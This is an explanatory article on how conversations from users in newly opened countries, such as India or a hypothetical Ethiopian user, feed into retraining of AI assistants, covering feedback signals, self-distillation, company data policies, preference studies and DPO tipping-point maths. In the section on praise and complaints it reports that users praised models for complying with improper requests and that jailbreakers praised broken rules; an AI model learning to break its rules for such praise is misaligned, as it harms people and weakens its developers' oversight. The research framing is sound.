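# How user data from new countries changes a language model over time

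## How do users' conversations become training data?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI are assistants that run on such models. Their developers train new versions partly on what people typed into earlier ones and on the replies those people praised, corrected or rejected. When an assistant spreads to new countries, different people supply this data, and the next version may change as a result. It may give different advice about family and money, or assume different customs when nobody has mentioned a country. Its refusals, the replies that decline all or part of a request, may change too.

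Interaction data consists of users' prompts (the messages they type), replies, ratings, corrections, and the edits they keep or undo. Retraining means updating a deployed model on newly collected data and releasing the result. Drift is a change in a model's behaviour across releases that nobody specified as a goal. For example, Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would train on EU users' chats with its assistant so that its models would better reflect European cultures, languages and history. Getting better at French history would be an intended change, but if the models also became readier to take sides on abortion, and nobody at Meta had asked for that, it would be drift.

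No published study isolates the effect of one country's user data on a leading commercial model. The available evidence comes from theory, experiments on small models, results from recommender systems, and companies' accounts of their own practice. These sources are not equally reliable.

### One conversation, four stages of training

Suppose a company opens its assistant in Ethiopia, and one of the first users there, Hanna, wants help with a text message. Her uncle has asked to borrow money for a cousin's wedding and she can't spare it. The assistant drafts three friendly sentences that turn him down plainly, and adds that setting boundaries with relatives is healthy. Hanna types back that she could never write to an elder like that. The message should start by asking after the family, and it should leave the door open. The second draft does both. She changes one word, copies it and presses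 the thumbs-up button. (Hanna is invented, and plenty of Ethiopians would prefer the first draft.)

The first draft relied on a cultural default, which is the norm or assumption a model applies when the user names no country or culture. Whether Hanna's objection can shift that default depends on the stage of training in which her conversation is used.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. These fragments are called tokens, and the model trains on trillions of them. The text can include users' chats. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information from users among the company's sources, along with public, partner and synthetic data, but does not tie it to a particular stage of training. Hanna's conversation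 would be a tiny fraction of the pretraining text, with no label showing which draft she liked. Her message could also enter the data if she posted it publicly and a later web crawl collected it.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Interaction data can supply the questions, the answers or both. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes one way this happens. Human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses. If a reviewer read Hanna's chat and wrote a third draft, the model would learn the reviewer's idea of how to write to an uncle, and would learn Hanna's only as far as the reviewer took it into account.

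Preference optimisation trains the model to give answers that people, or a model of people, prefer over alternatives. In the usual version people compare two replies to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. A common formula gives the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B, for prompt x, as

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

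where r is the reward model's score and σ is a curve that turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Hanna has produced a ready-made comparison, with draft two over draft one. Companies have used feedback in this way. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, recount how OpenAI took replies that ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual, added further labelled comparisons, and trained reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than GPT-3.5.

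The developer then uses the reward model in reinforcement learning. The language model writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Hanna's request can be one of these prompts even if nobody looks at her rating. The developer usually penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, often the version that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the distance between the two models' probabilities, so a large β permits only small changes. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly. For mathematics and code, an automatic test can replace the reward model, and users may then contribute only the tasks.

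Developers hope this process will sustain itself through a cycle known as the data flywheel, in which use produces data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more use. One cycle can take months, though Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described a retraining cycle of about five hours. The flywheel is as much a business theory as a technical one. More data from Ethiopia improves the product for Ethiopians only if the data is informative and the company acts on it.

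### What a thumbs-up leaves out

The developer learns from Hanna's thumbs-up that she liked the second draft, but not that the greeting was what mattered, or that she would have been happy with the first draft had the message been for her brother. A request for a regenerated answer is even vaguer, since people make one out of curiosity as well as dissatisfaction. Keeping or undoing an edit is closer to behaviour than to opinion, and companies do collect such signals. Google mentions in *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* that it uses accepted and rejected spelling suggestions, in anonymised or aggregated form, to improve features like spell check. But a kept edit may only mean that the user was in a hurry. Follow-up messages are the most informative because they can contain a reason, though they are also the hardest to turn into a number.

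In May 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about its feedback buttons. Of these, 76.0% had used the thumbs, 62.9% had rated an answer after regenerating it, and only 29.0% had written anything in the open text box. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve performance or report faults. Social or ethical concern about the output was the least common of the reasons listed. Cooper and Zafiroglu blame the design of the interface, which was the same for users everywhere, took feedback from one person at a time, and didn't let them revise a rating later.

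The survey is old for this field, and its sample is skewed. More than three quarters of respondents were under 35, 55.4% lived in Europe, and the recruiting platform's filter required fluent English. The survey therefore can't describe users in a newly opened country, but it does suggest who gives feedback. Daily users were more likely to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Region was also moderately associated with writing comments. If that pattern holds in a new market such as Ethiopia, the first feedback from there will come disproportionately from people who resemble those already giving feedback elsewhere.

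Follow-up messages come from a wider group, since people correct an assistant without meaning to give feedback. Until recently, it was unclear whether those corrections teach a model anything it couldn't work out alone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by asking models to improve flawed replies with and without the feedback. Among replies with errors the team had planted, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% without feedback and 95.6% with it, while the smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% and 77.9%. On real chats, the rates rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen, but these figures are rougher because the automatic grader agreed only weakly with human annotators.

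The team filtered for feedback that should apply to every future user with the same question, and only 47.9% of cases passed. Their example of a case to drop is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Hanna's correction is harder to classify because it is neither a personal preference like a diet nor a fix that everyone with a needy uncle would want. Dropping it leaves the cultural default unchanged, but keeping it applies her norm to users in Ohio.

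Developers often use AI judges to decide which of two replies is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested a judge on pairs in which only the reply written with feedback had fixed a planted error. For the larger model's replies, the judge picked the fixed one only 54.6% of the time. A developer who uses such a judge to screen user-driven changes will discard some real corrections. All the real chats in the study were in English, so it provides no evidence about complaints in other languages, such as Amharic.

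### Learning from the follow-up message itself

Most of these routes need somebody to label, filter or compare data. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a method called self-distillation, which skips those steps and trains a model directly from raw conversations. Distillation usually means training one model to match the outputs of a better one. In self-distillation, the better model is the same model after it has seen the user's complaint.

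The method cuts each conversation into triples: the history up to the user's latest prompt (x), the model's reply (y), and the user's next message (o). It then runs the model over its original reply twice. The first pass uses only the history. The second adds the user's follow-up to the prompt, with an instruction to treat it as a future message that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new reply. For each token of the old one, the method compares the two probabilities:

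$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here π is the model's probability, y_i is the token, and y_{<i} is the tokens before it. If a token is less likely given the follow-up, A_i is negative and training lowers the token's probability, while training raises the probability of tokens that become more likely.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and demands a YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for only YES or NO. The extra words are less likely given the complaint, so training penalizes them but can leave the YES alone. A thumbs-down would have penalized the whole reply. When the user's next message is unrelated to the reply, such as a sudden arithmetic question, the reply's probabilities with and without that message barely differ, and the model hardly changes. In Hanna's chat, the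 penalty should fall on the plain "no" and the remark about boundaries.

For their main test Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 conversations, about 50,000 triples, from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with older OpenAI models. They took these from a subset that keeps roughly 3% of WildChat, selected for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for revision. They also trained on 14,000 conversations drawn at random. The scores for Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, moved like this:

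| Benchmark | Before | After feedback-rich chats | After random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness, judged by a model) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts (mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

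These are small gains, and with random chats two of the five scores fall slightly. Self-distillation's advantage over plain imitation is much larger. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen3-4B to copy the assistant's replies in the same feedback-rich chats lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, while self-distillation raised it to 46.1. The copied replies came partly from weaker models, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. So the useful part of a chat log is largely how people react to the replies.

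None of these benchmarks tests cultural defaults, and none was built to track refusals, but there is a mathematical reason to think the method could change both. Under idealised assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the log-ratio for a whole reply equals the interacting user's own hidden reward for it, less a normalising term. Training therefore moves the model towards what that user wants, whoever the user is. In a separate experiment, they reversed a simulated user's style preferences after 250 interactions, for instance from short and casual to detailed and professional, and the model's style soon reversed too. The experiment tested only style, with one simulated user at a time, and the study didn't mix two populations with different values. The researchers warn that follow-ups may reward evasive or rule-breaking replies, and that the method can't by itself tell benign signals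 from hostile ones.

### What the companies say they use

Developers train on conversations from personal accounts but mostly exclude those from business accounts. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*, data sharing is on by default for ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro. OpenAI excludes ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu, as well as its API, which programmers use to build on the model. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) permit training on chats unless the user opts out. This rule covers Claude Free, Pro and Max, while Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* exempts Claude for Work, Government and Education, and the API.

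Google trains on Gemini chats, except temporary ones, while the "Keep activity" setting is on. Google says it won't use data from Workspace, its office suite, to train models that serve other products unless it has permission. Meta continually adds people's interactions with its AI features to its training data, and it lists no exempt types of account in its public statement on training data. PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that Meta doesn't train on private messages between people on Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger. People in some places, including the EU, also have a right to object.

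Rating a response can override a user's choice to opt out of training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out gives a thumbs up or down, the entire conversation may be used for training. Anthropic's terms contain the same exception, plus another for chats flagged for safety review. At Google, if a user with the activity setting off submits feedback, the last 24 hours of their chats can be used too. The data collected from people who opt out therefore comes mainly from those who reacted strongly enough to rate a response.

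Under these rules, a country's share of training data can differ widely from its share of use. If Ethiopians mostly reach the model through an employer's account or a local app built on the API, they may add very little training data, however many of them there are. A country where most users have free personal accounts adds much more.

None of the four companies states in these policies how many conversations it takes from each country, how many survive filtering, or how much weight each country's data gets in training. Google could probably produce some of these numbers easily, since it keeps language and location information with the chats its reviewers have read. Companies also fill gaps in their data artificially. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says that the company may generate multilingual examples and that synthetic data can supplement areas where real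 data is sparse. A model's Amharic could therefore change between releases without any contribution from Amharic speakers.

EU law requires limited disclosure. Under the template described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must say whether they trained on user interactions, in which media and from which services. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that developers must report whether they used a source, but not how much of it. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project grades the published summaries. For usefulness, it gives a D+ to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the graded Claude models and Meta's Muse Spark, and a C to Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

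### Who asks, what they ask, and what they reward

When an assistant launches in a new country, three things can change in its interaction data, and people often confuse them. The first is the mix of users, which now includes Hanna and her neighbours. This mix keeps changing after launch, since early adopters in any country tend to be better educated and more interested in technology than later users. The second is the mix of prompts, which changes if Ethiopians ask more questions about family loans and fewer about tax software. The third is the answers people reward, which may change if Ethiopian users choose differently from everyone else when shown the same two drafts.

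Only the last of these is a disagreement about what a good answer is, but the other two determine how much that disagreement affects the result. In an invented example, 30% of existing users who compare Hanna's two drafts prefer the indirect one, compared with 80% of Ethiopian users. If Ethiopians cast a tenth of the votes on such requests, the indirect draft gets 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 35% and loses. If Ethiopians are still a tenth of all users but ask about family loans so often that they cast half the votes on that topic, the indirect draft gets 55% and wins. A reward model trained on the pooled votes would then learn to favour it for everybody. A developer who tracked only users' preferences and the share of users from each country would have no warning of this shift, because neither has changed.

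## Do users in new countries supply different data?

People in different countries ask assistants for different things, and the users in any one country are an unrepresentative sample of its population. Business accounts, opt-outs and privacy law exclude some of these users from the training data. It is harder to establish whether the remaining users reward different answers from everyone else, partly because assistants rarely offer them answers that differ in values.

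### Who the users are

By June 2026, over half of ChatGPT's active users wrote to it mainly in a language other than English. The most common of these languages were Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had grown most as a share of users since July 2023. Over the same period, the number of weekly users rose fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries with low scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

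These are growth rates, and a region that began with few users can grow quickly and still have few. OpenAI plots each region relative to its own level in July 2023, so the chart doesn't show how many users Africa has. Its ranking of countries by messages per person has a similar limit. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that Haiti rose from 91st to 82nd in the first quarter of 2026 and Tanzania from 102nd to 96th, but a country can rise in the ranking without sending many messages.

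In February, OpenAI (2026) reported more than 100 million weekly users in India. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) cites the head of OpenAI's Indian business as saying that by November India had more weekly users than any other country, and twice as many as in January. He gave neither the January figure nor a new total. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that user counts can also include the same person twice, since people have several accounts and devices. Double counting matters less for training, which uses messages rather than user counts.

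Much of ChatGPT's growth in India came from low prices. *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a plan costing under five dollars a month, which OpenAI later gave away for a year to Indians who signed up from November 2025. OpenAI now wants to reach people who speak Hindi and regional languages, through voice features and cheap Android phones. The next Indian users may therefore have little in common with the current ones.

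ChatGPT's users in India are very young. Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026) reported in February that people aged 18 to 24 sent just under half of the country's ChatGPT messages, and people aged 18 to 34 sent about 80%. People aged 18 to 24 make up less than a fifth of India's adults. In some countries, use also differs by sex, which OpenAI guesses from first names. It found the most male-dominated use in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. In Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, users with typically feminine names sent clearly more messages than those with typically masculine ones. A model that learned from Pakistan's ChatGPT users would therefore mostly learn what Pakistani men like.

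### What they ask for

Indians use ChatGPT for technical tasks at nearly four times the global average rate, according to Rediff, and ask about twice as many questions about education as users in the median country. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* links heavy use of advanced features particularly to paying users. Indians also often use Claude for technical work. Anthropic found that 45.2% of Claude's tasks in India were related to software, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI statistics on ChatGPT users in India* reports.

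Requests to make, analyse or find images and other media made up more than 10% of ChatGPT messages in Brazil and Colombia in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 7.8% worldwide, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Use also varies within countries. In the Indian state of Assam, 22% of messages concern learning, about a fifth above the national level, and in Jammu and Kashmir nearly 10% concern health. *OpenAI ranks India among top AI markets globally, highlights adoption gap* reports that a few big cities, including Bengaluru and Hyderabad, account for much of the country's advanced use.

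Tasks also change over time, and not only because users arrive from new countries. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) examined OpenAI Signals, the company's public usage data, which are now based on a million messages a month.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
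| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users with typically feminine names | 42.2% | 51.8% |

Rijo found the same changes in most of the roughly 150 countries covered, so a growing share of users in new markets can't be the main explanation. OpenAI's own products account for part of the change. The company released a new image generator in April 2026, and many programmers have presumably moved to Codex, its separate coding agent, which the data leave out. If a model changes after a launch in Brazil, changes among its American users may be part of the reason.

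The categories are also too coarse to capture much about culture. A language model sorts each message into one of 24 types, which OpenAI then merges into seven topics. Hanna's request for help with her uncle would probably count as "personal writing or communication", and so would a request from Ohio for help with a thank-you note. A country's share of "writing" could therefore look ordinary even if its users wanted help with very different kinds of letters.

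*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 language models. The researchers sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and tested whether age, sex, religion, ethnicity and region of birth predicted which topics people raised. About 11% of the links they tested were statistically significant, at a level where chance alone would produce 1%. For example, people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

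But people with different backgrounds often sent similar messages. Kirk and colleagues looked at small groups of nearly identical messages and found that 84% of the groups had at least as varied a mix of people as random sampling would produce. One group, asking whether God exists, contained seven religious and seven irreligious participants. The instructions pushed people towards controversial subjects, so the experiment doesn't show how often Kenyans would raise abortion unprompted. It does suggest that people from different places will often ask a model the same question, and their preferences about the answer can conflict.

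### Who drops out before training

OpenAI is selling many business and education accounts in India, and by default it doesn't train on data from these accounts. Tata Group plans to give ChatGPT Enterprise to its employees over several years, starting with hundreds of thousands at its software company, TCS. OpenAI has also announced more than 100,000 education licences for institutions including a leading management school and a leading medical institute. If these people stop using personal accounts, India's share of ChatGPT use could rise while the training data loses conversations with its programmers, managers and medical students.

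Other users opt out, an option that isn't limited to countries with strict privacy laws. ConductAtlas' *User Control Over Model Training Opt-Out*, an archive of company terms, records it in OpenAI's policy for the rest of the world.

Opt-outs distort the data only if the people who leave differ from those who stay, and the difference has to be large. Suppose 60% of a country's users prefer cautious answers about personal matters, and 20% of them opt out, against 5% of everyone else. Cautious users then make up 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.38) = 56% of those who remain. They would lose their majority only if about 37% of them opted out. Differences in who adopts an assistant probably skew the data more, at least in India, where one age group sends more than twice its share of messages.

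Signals also excludes people who opted out of training, as Rijo notes, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) doesn't cover business accounts. The September 2026 figures are therefore a better description of the users whose data OpenAI can train on than of its users as a whole, but they can't show how the excluded users differ.

Privacy law gives some people a stronger way to keep their data out of training. In the EU, companies that train on personal data without consent generally rely on the "legitimate interests" provision of the General Data Protection Regulation, and people may object to that use. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to block Meta's plan to train on public posts. Brazil's data protection authority stopped Meta from training on Brazilians' posts in July 2024, but lifted its order at the end of August after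 the company agreed to notify users and make objecting easier. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 relies mainly on consent, which people can withdraw, and has no general right to object. The Act's main duties apply eighteen months after the government published its rules in November 2025.

A right to object removes data only when people exercise it, and outsiders don't know how many people in each country have objected. OpenAI could probably work out how far each country's share of feedback differs from its share of use, because OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists users' countries and when they submit feedback among the data the company collects.

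Meta argued in 2025 that it needs Europeans' data to build models that reflect European culture. The argument is convincing for dialects, jokes and local knowledge, since people type these out and a model can imitate them. It is weaker for values. If the Europeans who care most about privacy are the most likely to object to Meta using their data, the sample will represent Europeans least well on privacy, the issue on which Europe is supposed to be distinctive. Even if nobody objected, more chats would help only if people's reactions to the replies contained information about their values.

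### Do people in different countries prefer different answers?

PRISM is one of the few datasets that can help answer this question, because each rating comes with a profile of the person who gave it. Participants typed a message and received replies from up to four models, each limited to about 50 words so that length wouldn't determine the ratings. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a number from 1 to 100 that participants didn't see. The best-rated model then continued the conversation. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something people in their community disagree about.

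The researchers ranked the models by how often each beat the others, using ratings from only the 1,246 people who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation. The ranking varied with the raters' region. Mistral-7b, a small French model, rose seven places among participants from Africa. A small Llama model from Meta fell seven places in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four among Americans.

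These regional shifts in ranking are weak evidence of different values. Rankings based on only 100 random people were so noisy that the top ten models came out almost level, and most regions in the sample contained few countries. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations on controversial subjects and badly in unguided ones, so participants in two regions could rank it differently because they picked different subjects, even if their tastes were the same. The style of a reply also affected its score. Refusals lowered the score substantially, line breaks lowered it and numbered lists raised it, though all the features that the researchers measured explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Mistral-7b may have done well with African raters because its replies were less evasive, or by chance.

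The participants were also paid crowdworkers who spoke English, and almost all the conversations were in English. An Amharic speaker might hate a blunt letter to an uncle in Amharic but find it normal in English. The experiment dates from late 2023, and every model in it is obsolete. This matters less than the use of English, because the question is how people disagree.

PRISM is more informative about disagreement within a country. In the American sample, which roughly matched the census, no model was people's favourite more than 45% of the time when it competed with three others drawn at random. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, average ratings in the whole American sample tended to be higher than with a representative panel, but non-white participants were worse off. A company that tracks only average satisfaction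 won't notice this kind of loss to a minority.

### Answers too alike to choose between

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study led from Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) removed one of PRISM's weaknesses by deliberately writing replies that differed in values. They used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One contrasts traditional and religious beliefs with "secular-rational" values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other contrasts "survival" values (economic and physical security) with "self-expression" (individual autonomy).

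The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60, which included travel tips and help with writing. Each request came with four replies. For most requests, two replies were at opposite ends of one of these dimensions, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the ordinary output of Llama 3.3, a Meta model. Professionals translated the requests and the prepared replies into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

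People's choices clustered around the balanced reply in all five countries, but each country had substantial numbers of people with every combination of traditional or secular and security-minded or individualist values. Users from India therefore bring a range of values, and they divide over the same questions that already divide Americans and Italians, though perhaps in different proportions.

The models varied much less than the people. Zhang and colleagues put the same requests to 21 leading models, and nearly all the English answers expressed secular and self-expressive values, matching only 41% of human preference scores. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The 41% should be treated with some caution because an AI judge classified the models' answers, and it agreed with the labels on the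 prepared replies 80–91% of the time. The main analysis also left out every case in which a participant chose the plain Llama reply, so it may exaggerate the difference between people and models.

This sameness limits what ratings can teach. In the preference formula from training, only the difference between two replies' rewards matters. Suppose that for users in country c the reward has two parts:

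$$r_c(x,y) = q(x,y) + \theta_c\, v(y)$$

Here q is quality that everyone recognises, v(y) is how traditional the reply is, and θ_c is how much users in country c like that. The difference between two replies is then

$$q(x,A) - q(x,B) + \theta_c\,\big(v(A) - v(B)\big)$$

If both replies are equally secular, the last term is zero whatever θ_c is, so the developer could collect a million votes on such pairs from Ethiopia without learning θ_c for Ethiopians. If Hanna's assistant had offered her two drafts that both flatly refused her uncle, her vote would have shown only which refusal was better written.

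Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four replies in the usual way, by running a model repeatedly with some randomness. Only 15% of the sets contained at least one reply reflecting traditional values, and 30% contained one reflecting survival values. More randomness didn't reliably help, because it changes the wording more than the outlook. Asking a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" all at once raised the shares to 60% and 53%. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, since including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

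They then tested whether a model could learn from each sort of data. An AI judge simulated users who always favoured one value, such as tradition, by choosing between replies to PRISM's opening messages. The same judge then compared models fine-tuned on those choices with the originals. Models trained on choices between ordinary replies, including PRISM's own from 21 different models, did little better than chance. Those trained on choices between the deliberately varied replies won around 70–90% of the time. Real users are less consistent than this judge, so these results are best read as an upper limit, and real users' choices between ordinary replies would probably teach a model little about their values.

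On this basis, the team collected Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts. Developers can use the dataset to study disagreements that an ordinary log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would miss.

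Deployed assistants usually show one reply, and sometimes two from the same company's models, which is worse for this purpose than the sets of four replies that Zhang and colleagues criticise. Users can still type what they want. Hanna did this when she explained how one writes to an elder, and her message added an option to the data that the model hadn't offered. If a new country's norms get into a model through use, they are more likely to come from written corrections than from ratings, at least until users adapt to the assistant and stop correcting it.

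### What a rating means in different places

Replies from different countries may differ because people use the same scale differently. *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) found that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the middle of a scale more often than students in Canada and the United States. The American students used the extremes most, though the differences were modest.

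The language of a question also affects how people answer it. Harzing (2006), in *Response Styles in Cross-National Survey Research*, compared 26 countries and found that people gave more middling answers to questionnaires in English and more extreme ones in their native language. Both studies concern questionnaires, not chatbots, but rating a chatbot on a slider is a similar task. An assistant that adds Amharic could therefore receive more extreme ratings from the same Ethiopian users even if the quality of its answers had not changed.

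The damage from differences in how people use a rating scale depends on how the developer uses the ratings. In an invented example, users in one country give a poor reply 60 points and a good one 70, while users in another give the same replies 80 and 95. A developer who counts anything above 75 as praise will train on the second country's poor replies and discard the first country's good ones. A developer who looks only at which reply each person preferred will get the same result from both countries. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are hard to compare between people, and they converted the scores into wins and losses before ranking the models. A thumbs-up on a single reply can't be converted into a win or loss, because there is no second reply to compare it with.

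In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied praise and complaints in two public collections of chats: WildChat, from a free chatbot service, and LMSYS, from a website where people compare models. In both, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request.

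The requests behind praised replies were also the best written of all in WildChat but the worst in LMSYS, where many came from people trying to jailbreak the model, which means talking it out of its safety rules. They praised it to keep it going. So praise tended to follow a good answer to a demanding request in WildChat, but often followed a broken rule in LMSYS. Praise from LMSYS's users would have badly misled a developer who had learned to trust it from WildChat's. Neither collection represents a country, but the first users in a new market could differ from existing users as much as these two groups differed from each other.

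Refusals sharply lowered a model's ratings in PRISM, but they had less effect on feedback in the other two collections. They made up less than 3% of replies in both, and Liu and colleagues found them about as often before praise as before complaints. One possible reason for the difference is that PRISM's participants had to rate every reply, while an ordinary user who meets a refusal can close the window and leave no feedback to train on.

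Liu and colleagues got mixed results from training on raw praise and complaints, using a method that encourages praised replies and discourages the others. With feedback from LMSYS, Vicuna-7B, a small open model, stayed at 6.09 on one benchmark and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a harder one. Mistral-7B, another small model, improved on the first benchmark and barely changed on the harder one.

Software struggles to recognise feedback. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort users' messages into praise, complaint and neither. It was right 55.4% of the time on conversations that they had labelled in full. They did not compare its accuracy across languages, and any gap could be mistaken for a difference in what users like. If a detector trained mostly on English missed half of the politely worded complaints in Amharic, Ethiopian users would appear more satisfied than they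 are.

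## What does one model learn from two populations that disagree?

In the family-loan example, existing users choose Hanna's plain refusal over her indirect draft 70% of the time, while Ethiopian users choose it 20% of the time. If the developer pools their votes and the model can't tell the two groups apart, a small rise in Ethiopia's share of the votes can reverse what the model writes for everyone. If the prompt shows who is asking, the model can learn a different answer for each group. Both results follow from the mathematics of a single round of training, but real models separate groups less cleanly than this.

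### From pooled votes to a trained model

Most reward models use the preference formula given earlier, known as the Bradley-Terry model (1952). The chance that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Training fits the scores to the votes. If X wins a fraction p of its comparisons with Y, the best-fitting difference in scores is log(p/(1 − p)).

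Let X be the direct draft and Y the indirect one. If Ethiopians supply a share w of the comparisons, the pooled rate is

$$p = 0.7(1-w) + 0.2w = 0.7 - 0.5w$$

which crosses one half at w = 0.4.

The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty's weight, written β earlier, is τ here. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution. For a fixed prompt, the trained model's probability of writing answer y is proportional to the reference model's probability times a factor that grows with the score r:

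$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

The method in the paper's title, DPO for short, skips the reward model but aims at the same solution. With two answers, the formulas combine into

$$\frac{\pi(X)}{\pi(Y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(X)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

A τ of 0.1 raises the odds in the pooled vote to the tenth power, so a narrow lead of 52.5% to 47.5% becomes odds of about 2.7 to 1. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) describes 0.1 as a common default for DPO. The figures in the table are for a reference model that produces the two drafts equally often.

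| Ethiopian share of votes | Pooled preference for the direct draft | Model gives the direct draft, τ = 0.1 | Model gives the direct draft, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | over 99.9% | 70% |
| 20% | 60% | 98% | 60% |
| 35% | 52.5% | 73% | 52.5% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 47.5% | 27% | 47.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 2% | 40% |

With τ = 1, the model follows the pooled vote and changes gradually. With τ = 0.1, raising the Ethiopian share of votes from zero to 20% makes almost no difference, but raising it from 35% to 45% reverses the default. A developer who sees no change after a launch therefore can't conclude that further growth is harmless. Every topic has its own tipping point, though, so an average over thousands of prompts could move smoothly while individual defaults flip.

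Chance can also flip a default near the tipping point. If the developer has only 100 votes on such requests and 35% of voters are Ethiopian, the direct draft will lose more than a quarter of the time, even though the population the voters are drawn from slightly prefers it.

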